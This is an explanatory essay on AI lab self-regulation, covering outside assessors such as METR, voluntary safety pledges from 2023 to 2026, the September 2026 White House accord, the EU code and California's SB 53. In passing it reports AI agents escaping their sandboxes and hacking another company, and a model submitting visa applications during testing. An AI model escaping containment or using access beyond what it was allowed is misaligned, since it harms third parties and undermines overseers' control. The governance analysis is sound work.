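An assessor's wish to be invited back casts much less doubt on a critical report than on a favorable one, because it gives the assessor little reason to invent problems (though an assessor whose donors worry about AI might exaggerate them). METR's criticisms of Anthropic are therefore more convincing than its agreement that the risk was low.

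METR's record is also somewhat reassuring. It called the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate, and Anthropic gave METR more access later that year. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about risk in both reviews. A harder test would come if an assessor concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to release.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could prove or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. If independent assessors can't publish their evidence, the public has to trust their judgement instead of the company's, and other researchers can't improve the methods. This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a weaker one to checking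 simpler claims, such as that a company's monitors are switched on. Auditors could start with those.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", like the body that oversees American financial auditors, that could revoke accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. The industry standards body that developers are planning would need similar independence to oversee auditors. If such a body also assigned assessors to companies, assessors would have less reason to worry that an unwelcome finding would keep them from being invited back.

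## Voluntary commitments from 2023 to 2026

METR can work inside Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed to let it in, and most of the other safety practices also began as promises. People call all of these promises voluntary, but a company that breaks one may face anything from bad publicity to a large fine. There are roughly five degrees:

- **A company's own policy.** The company wrote it and can rewrite it. Safety frameworks began this way.
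- **A joint pledge.** Several companies make the same promise in public. Outsiders can compare them, but nobody can enforce it. The Seoul commitments of 2024 are an example.
- **A pledge under threat of regulation.** Companies promise partly to delay or soften a law. The White House commitments of July 2023 fit best here.
- **A code that eases legal compliance.** A company can refuse to sign, but the law behind the code still applies to it. The EU's code of practice works this way.
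- **A promise that the law later enforces.** The company chose the words, and a government can fine it for not keeping to them. California now treats safety frameworks like this.

Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice, but some are now legally enforceable. Anthropic voluntarily published its first framework in September 2023. In May 2024, 16 companies pledged in Seoul to publish their own. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers that don't follow their own frameworks.

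### The White House commitments of July 2023

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises at the White House:

1. Have both staff and outsiders red-team new models before release.
2. Share information about risks with governments and one another.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from theft, including by insiders.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.
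5. Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, their limits and their appropriate uses.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The last of these isn't a safety practice. The promises about particular models also applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, which included GPT-4. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, made similar commitments that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*.

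The prospect of regulation helped to produce the companies' promises. President Biden's administration was already preparing an executive order on AI and said it would seek legislation. The companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Biden's order followed in October 2023 and required developers of the largest models to give the government their test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the promises remained in place.

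### London and Seoul

In September 2023, the UK's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* named six that did so on October 27: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The summit's list of policies also includes Inflection. The request covered nine optional processes listed by the government, and the companies responded with their own policies.

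The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. The original 16 signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and also companies from outside the US, such as France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai). They agreed to:

- assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards
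- explain what they would do if a model reached a threshold
- assign responsibility for all this inside the company
- publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025

The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. This is the strongest promise in any of the joint pledges, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have reached them.

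### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act includes little detail on how to do this. The code of practice, published in July 2025, adds that detail, and following it is an accepted way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

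The code's safety and security chapter asks companies to write a framework and decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. They must consider at least four dangers: biological, chemical and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Before release, they send regulators a report on the model, usually with evidence from independent evaluators. They then monitor the model and must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

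Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to show its compliance in some other way.

The table compares these commitments with the White House accord of September 2026:

| Practice | White House, 2023 | UK request, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
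|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment before release** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Model evaluations or red-teaming** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Implied |
| **Controls before release, such as during training** | Security only | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, during training |
| **Staged release** | No | No separate heading | No | Listed as an option | No |
| **Monitoring after release** | Reports of flaws | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
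| **Security of weights** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Internal audit** | No | No separate heading | No | One way to comply | Close to it |
| **Outside assessment** | Red-teaming | Yes | Companies explain any outside role | Yes, with exceptions | Yes |

Unlike the early pledges, which are mostly about models, the accord mainly covers how a company checks itself. Its biggest omission is the security of model weights. It mentions cybersecurity only as an area in which models might be dangerous, even though reviewers reportedly found two of its signatories vulnerable to hackers working for governments.

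### The White House accord of September 2026

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" here just means AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The company signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

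The accord has four layers, whose text webindia123 reports almost in full:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models don't hack or get into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** The team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that problems get fixed.
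3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider independently assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent board committee.** It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law, but said they would carry them out anyway.

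The idea for the accord came from one of the companies. Zuckerberg thought of it after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. He sent round a draft, and Huang gathered support for it. Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. A company that drafts its own obligations has little reason to include one it would struggle to meet. But six competitors signed within about a week, and they might not have done so if a government had written something stricter.

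Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the other companies agreed to it. Amazon develops Ergo, the best American open-weight model. No Chinese developer signed either, though Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission. The commission is the agency best placed to treat a broken public promise as deception, because it can take action against companies that deceive consumers. But it would have a hard time proving that a company had broken a promise to have "robust" controls.

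It is hard to say how voluntary the accord was, but it is closer to a joint pledge made under political pressure than to the commitments of July 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had hacked other organisations, and in a September poll 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The Center for American Progress also calls the government's use of export controls against Anthropic's models in June unprecedented. But Trump promised on the day of the signing not to limit AI's development, so the companies had little reason to fear a new federal law.

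*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the companies were already doing some of what the accord asks, or had promised to. Anthropic, for example, had already given METR access for a pilot assessment. The commitments to a board committee and an internal team require more of most signatories, since companies' safety frameworks had offered little or nothing on internal audit. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents.

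The accord doesn't ask companies to report incidents to the government, but the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, soon told them to. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). The task force, led by the director of national intelligence, warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

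### The first deadlines

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force met representatives of the six companies. Stan lists what the White House said each had agreed to:

| Deadline | Commitment | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| **December 31, 2026** | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team is independent of executives |
| **December 31, 2026** | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see and publish, and when the audit must finish |
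| **December 31, 2026** | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must work |
| **January 31, 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How demanding the minimum is, and whether outsiders can read it |
| **January 31, 2027** | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Who counts as independent, and what happens if the company has not complied |

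The December plans must cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, and include a process for stopping models from getting into systems in unexpected ways, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the controls are meant for monitoring models in undefined "critical areas".

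The developer of the hypothetical model Tern could meet all five deadlines without anyone checking Tern. On December 30 it appoints two engineers as its internal team, signs a contract with an evaluator who will start in March, and publishes a two-page roadmap. In January it writes a one-page standard that its existing controls already meet. Its board committee then meets for an hour, reads these documents and finds that the company has complied.

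The auditor would also start work in early January, a month before the standards are ready, and would have to either wait for them or risk their independence by helping to write them.

The dates are still an improvement, because anyone can see on January 1 whether a company has named an auditor. The deadlines aren't legally binding. LaCasse calls them "binding" in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, citing Semafor, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the same Semafor report as calling the accord itself "nonbinding".

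### A standards body and a royal pledge

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body by early 2027 that could define the competence required of AI auditors. Tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to reports summarised by Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Even if it opens on schedule, the six companies will probably have hired their auditors by then.

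The idea grew out of a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, modeled on FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokerage firms. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA. It can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. The labs first wanted federal oversight for their own body too, but gave up on it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration. Their current plan therefore lacks the legal backing and government supervision that give FINRA its power, and the new body's enforcement powers are still unknown.

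Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, as The Straits Times (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Gomez doesn't object to safety rules as such, and Cohere signed both the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments. His objection is strongest against rules with a high fixed cost, because a $2 million test would be a minor expense for Google but could keep a small company out of the market. Giving smaller companies and independent experts seats on the proposed standards body's board would partly address this.

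The Dumfries House Principles, announced in early December 2026, are much vaguer. King Charles III invited developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that works on relations between the UK and the US, drafted the ten principles. The signatories, who include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, promise AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control. An auditor would find it much harder to check whether a company has respected human dignity than whether it has a board committee. LaCasse notes that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

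### When the law enforces a company's own promise

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely heavily on safety frameworks that companies write themselves. The table gives each law's position in early December 2026, alongside the EU's:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
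| **Main duty** | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
| **Time to report a serious incident** | Two to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

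SB 53's main duties apply to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. In their frameworks, these developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks, set thresholds, protect unreleased weights, use outside assessors and manage the risks of internal use. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. These duties apply whether or not a developer signed the accord, which Microsoft and Amazon did not.

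The law specifies which subjects a framework must cover but mostly lets the company decide what to promise. Suppose Tern's developer promises to test every new model for 30 days, while a competitor promises "appropriate" testing. If both test for only 20 days, California could fine Tern's developer for breaking its own rule but would struggle to show that the competitor had broken anything. The more specific promise carries more legal risk, which gives every company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

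Tern's developer could also change its promise to 20 days, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement constrains the developer because journalists and customers would see it lower its standard. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company follows its framework. A company therefore can't safely claim to follow a practice it has abandoned, which closes a gap that purely voluntary pledges leave.

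A $1 million penalty is small for any company large enough to face SB 53's main duties, at most 0.2% of its revenue. The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover up to $600 million. The EU can also judge whether a company has reduced its risks adequately, whereas the American laws mainly require a company to do what it said it would. Illinois requires a yearly outside audit, but California and New York do not.

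In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents left their sandboxes and hacked another company, yet lawyers could argue about whether SB 53's definitions required a report. As enacted, the law requires a report if a developer loses control of a model and someone is injured or killed, which didn't happen here. It also requires one if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only in some circumstances and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A rule requiring reports of any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would have been clearer.

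Duball reports that a class-action suit over that incident accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law and cites SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, so the plaintiffs must base their claim on the older law.

In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI counts the White House commitments among the foundations Congress could build on. Congress has not agreed on a law, and Trump opposes one. Some members have tried to override the states' AI laws instead. If they succeeded without creating a federal duty, a developer could again ignore its own framework in the United States without risking a fine under these state laws.

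## Whether labs keep their commitments, and whether promises are enough

If Congress did override the state laws, much would depend on how well companies keep promises that nobody can enforce. Take the imaginary promise by Tern's developer to test every new model for 30 days. It raises three questions that need separate answers:

- **Could anyone show that the company had broken the promise?** Yes, unlike with a promise of "appropriate" testing.
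- **Did the company keep it?** Someone with the test records could tell, but a customer reading Tern's system card might not be able to.
- **Did keeping it lower the risk?** Only if the company used the extra days to find or fix something it would otherwise have missed.

Anyone can judge how specific a promise is by reading it. Public evidence shows fairly well whether a company published what it promised to publish, but it rarely shows what happened inside the company. There is very little evidence on whether keeping promises has made models safer, because that would require a comparison with similar companies that made no promises.

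### Three attempts to score the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and applied them to the 15 original signatories and Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024, rather than leaks or news reports, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

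The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences. Some signatories also do little model development, so they had few weights to protect.

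The scores can also be too generous. A company that already paid outsiders to find flaws would earn the point even if the promise had changed nothing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been kept, and that companies report what they have done, perhaps six months after signing.

The nonprofit SaferAI looked at how much companies promise. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%.

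When a company calls stronger promises impractical, a good reply is that a competitor has usually made each of them already. It is less clear that any one company could take on all of them.

Vague wording explains many of the low marks. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The benchmark is also demanding because it draws on methods that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop. And since the rating covers only documents, a company could score better or worse than its actual practices deserve.

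The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more ground. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall results from July 2026 and three of the six areas:

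| Company | Overall | Previous edition | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Preparing for extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| **OpenAI** | C | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | C | C+ | C | D |
| **Meta** | D+ | D | D+ | C- | F |
| **Z.ai** | D- | D | F | D- | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- | D- | F | D- | F |
| **xAI** | F | D | D- | D | F |
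| **DeepSeek** | F | D | F | F | F |
| **Mistral** | F | Not graded | F | F | F |

These grades depend heavily on who gives them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several panel members, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. That could explain a low mark for safeguards, but it is a weak reason for not publishing a full safety framework.

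The bigger weakness is that the institute has to rely mainly on public documents and on companies' answers to its survey, which four of the nine didn't return. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, and OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment. The reviewers had no way of knowing that about a week before that date, one of OpenAI's agents had reached the internet from its sandbox, in the run-up to the Hugging Face incident. The index also leaves out spending on model-weight security because companies disclose so little about it, so readers can't use it to tell whether the zeros in the White House study reflect secrecy or neglect.

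### Promises kept, missed and rewritten

The easiest promise to check is the Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework, because it had a deadline, the Paris summit in February 2025. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 20 organisations eventually agreed to the Seoul commitments. SaferAI found only 12 companies with frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight signatories were ten months late. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai, one of the original signatories, still had none. It described the company's approach as deferring to government guidance, which may be sensible in China but doesn't fulfil the commitment.

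Whether Google kept its promise is less clear. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that reports a model's abilities and limits, although it had promised the White House that it would publish such reports. Google called the release experimental and published a card in April. Since the promise set no deadline, Google could say it had kept it. But people were already using the model by then, and a safety report is most useful to them before they start. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* uses the episode to show how hard it is for the public to check compliance when a company's own council reviews whether it follows its framework.

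Anthropic kept an important promise in May 2025. Its policy required stronger safeguards once a model might help people make chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model had reached that threshold. Anthropic says it developed more accurate filters for dangerous requests because of the requirement. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first framework, and that some companies later built similar filters.

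This is probably the best evidence that a promise changed what a lab did, though most of it comes from the lab itself. It's weaker evidence that risk fell, since nobody knows how many people would have used the model to make a weapon. Anthropic had also narrowed the security half of the standard that month.

The most disputed case is the promise to pause. Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The February 24, 2026 version dropped this requirement.

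Anthropic gave three reasons for easing its safety commitments. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth and away from safety rules. And the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

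Another problem with the old policy was that a company's staff had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so could force the company to pause.

Whether Anthropic broke its commitments depends on what it had promised. GovAI points to an escape clause in a footnote. The first version of the clause let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version extended this to any rival about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also let signatories change their approach if they publicly explained why, which Anthropic did.

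Few people seem to have read the pledge that way. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses among the Sirens. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

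Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had to choose between pausing and breaking it. GovAI's two analysts disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have followed. They also note that the company kept its existing safeguards and began publishing risk reports. Their view seems right as a judgement of Anthropic's honesty. But the pledge was written for a time when pausing would be expensive, and it doesn't protect outsiders much if the company can withdraw it as that time approaches.

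The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

Companies then began to pause releases anyway. Rugaber and colleagues reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, 2026, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November. Both decisions followed months of alarming incidents and bad publicity, which probably influenced them more than either company's framework did.

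### Why each company gains by cutting tests

Anthropic's remark about competitors describes a well-known problem in game theory, the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Tern's developer and one rival are each about to launch a model. Each can run full safety tests or cut them short and launch sooner. The profits in this table are imaginary:

| | Rival runs full tests | Rival cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Tern's developer runs full tests** | Both make $800 million | Tern's developer makes $300 million, rival makes $1,000 million |
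| **Tern's developer cuts tests** | Tern's developer makes $1,000 million, rival makes $300 million | Both make $500 million |

If the rival runs full tests, Tern's developer can raise its profit from $800 million to $1,000 million by cutting its own tests. If the rival cuts tests, doing the same raises the profit of Tern's developer from $300 million to $500 million. Cutting tests adds $200 million either way, and the rival faces the same choice. Both therefore cut tests, and each makes $500 million instead of the $800 million it would have made if both had run full tests. The shared loss might come from accidents that put customers off AI altogether.

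A promise to run full tests changes nothing here, even if both companies are sincere when they make it, because there is no penalty for breaking it.

They may behave better if they expect to meet again. Suppose each company runs full tests until it catches the other cutting, and from then on cuts tests too. A company that cheats gains $200 million on each release until its rival finds out, then loses $300 million on every release after that. Let p be the chance, after each release, that there will be another one with similar stakes. If cheating always comes to light, honest testing pays when

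800 / (1 − p) ≥ 1,000 + 500p / (1 − p)

which works out as p ≥ 0.4. The companies can therefore sustain full testing if there is at least a 40% chance of another round.

This stops working when a company thinks whoever wins the current race will keep the lead permanently. If Tern could speed up research so much that its developer would never fall behind, the rival would have no later chance to retaliate.

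It also breaks down when nobody can see the cheating. If a rival has only a chance q of noticing cut tests after each release, the condition becomes

p ≥ 200 / (200 + 300q)

If dishonest testing has a 10% chance of being noticed, honest testing is in a lab's interest only when another round is at least 87% likely. An embedded assessor who noticed dishonest testing 80% of the time would lower that threshold to 45%.

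Verification also makes conditional promises possible. Each company could agree to run full tests only if a trusted outsider confirmed that the other was doing the same. Then either both would run full tests and make $800 million each, or both would cut testing and make $500 million each, so both would prefer to test.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But they would stop only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Nobody has defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide, so these offers do not yet require the companies to do anything.

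A legal penalty can deter a developer from cheating even on a single release, as long as the expected fine is more than the $200 million it would gain. California's $1 million maximum would be far too small, even if the state caught every offender. The EU's maximum for a developer with $20 billion in turnover, $600 million, would be enough if the company thought it had more than a one-in-three chance of being caught and fined the full amount.

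Real markets have more than two companies, which makes agreement harder. Even if the six that signed the White House accord made a pact, each would still worry about Chinese developers. The real profits are also unknown. If customers or courts punished careless companies severely enough, cutting tests would lose money and the dilemma would disappear. Much of the dispute over self-regulation is about whether customers or courts punish carelessness that severely.

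### Can companies police themselves?

Supporters of self-regulation tend to argue that safety is good business. At the White House signing, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said "safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On this view, a company that cuts tests risks losing customers, being sued and scaring off investors.

They also doubt that governments could do better. Trump said it was very hard for outsiders to get into the models because "they're very complex". Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had helped make the legislative proposals in an earlier House report obsolete. Wang and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the 2023 commitments, grant that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than avoiding legal trouble, and follow the same practices in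 several countries.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more measured than some other supporters of the September accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he describes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but adds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. By contrast, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. KQED reported in *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* that founders and venture capitalists in San Francisco were very enthusiastic about the government's hands-off approach.

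Labs know their models best, which is a good reason to let them help design the tests, but their expertise doesn't mean they should also decide whether the results are good enough. Fast progress doesn't rule out legislation either, since California lets companies update the frameworks it enforces.

Concern for its reputation can push a lab to keep its commitments only if people find out what the lab is doing. The public learned of the warnings from OpenAI's staff only after the agents had broken into another company.

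Lawsuits and investors are harder to dismiss. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But courts enforce liability by law, so relying on it means accepting that promises aren't enough. A company can also cause more harm than it can pay for, and investors have little reason to worry about the rest. Basu notes that Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the same prospectus, while laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

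Critics object mainly to that gap between who profits and who gets hurt. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that the only way to reduce the harm to Americans was "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics". He said those dynamics were driving developers to make unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people". The payoff table fits his complaint because it contains only the companies' profits, so if Tern helped criminals shut down a hospital, the table wouldn't include the patients' losses.

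Pascal's "only" is too strong. Anthropic's filters and both companies' pauses suggest that labs sometimes act without a law that requires it. But labs haven't shown that they would do so without outside scrutiny and with a competitor about to overtake them.

Other critics want to build on the voluntary system. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution stresses the need to make labs' decisions serve the public interest.

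Some labs have asked for part of this themselves. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. Such a requirement would help with the dilemma, because a company that paid for thorough evaluation would know its American competitors had to do the same.

It still wouldn't settle what happens after an evaluator finds a problem. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't by themselves change companies' behaviour. She wants agreed ways to measure safety, a channel for telling relevant outsiders about failed checks, clear responsibilities and a duty to fix what the testers find. Without these, an evaluator could report that Tern's filter doesn't work, and the developer could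 launch Tern anyway.
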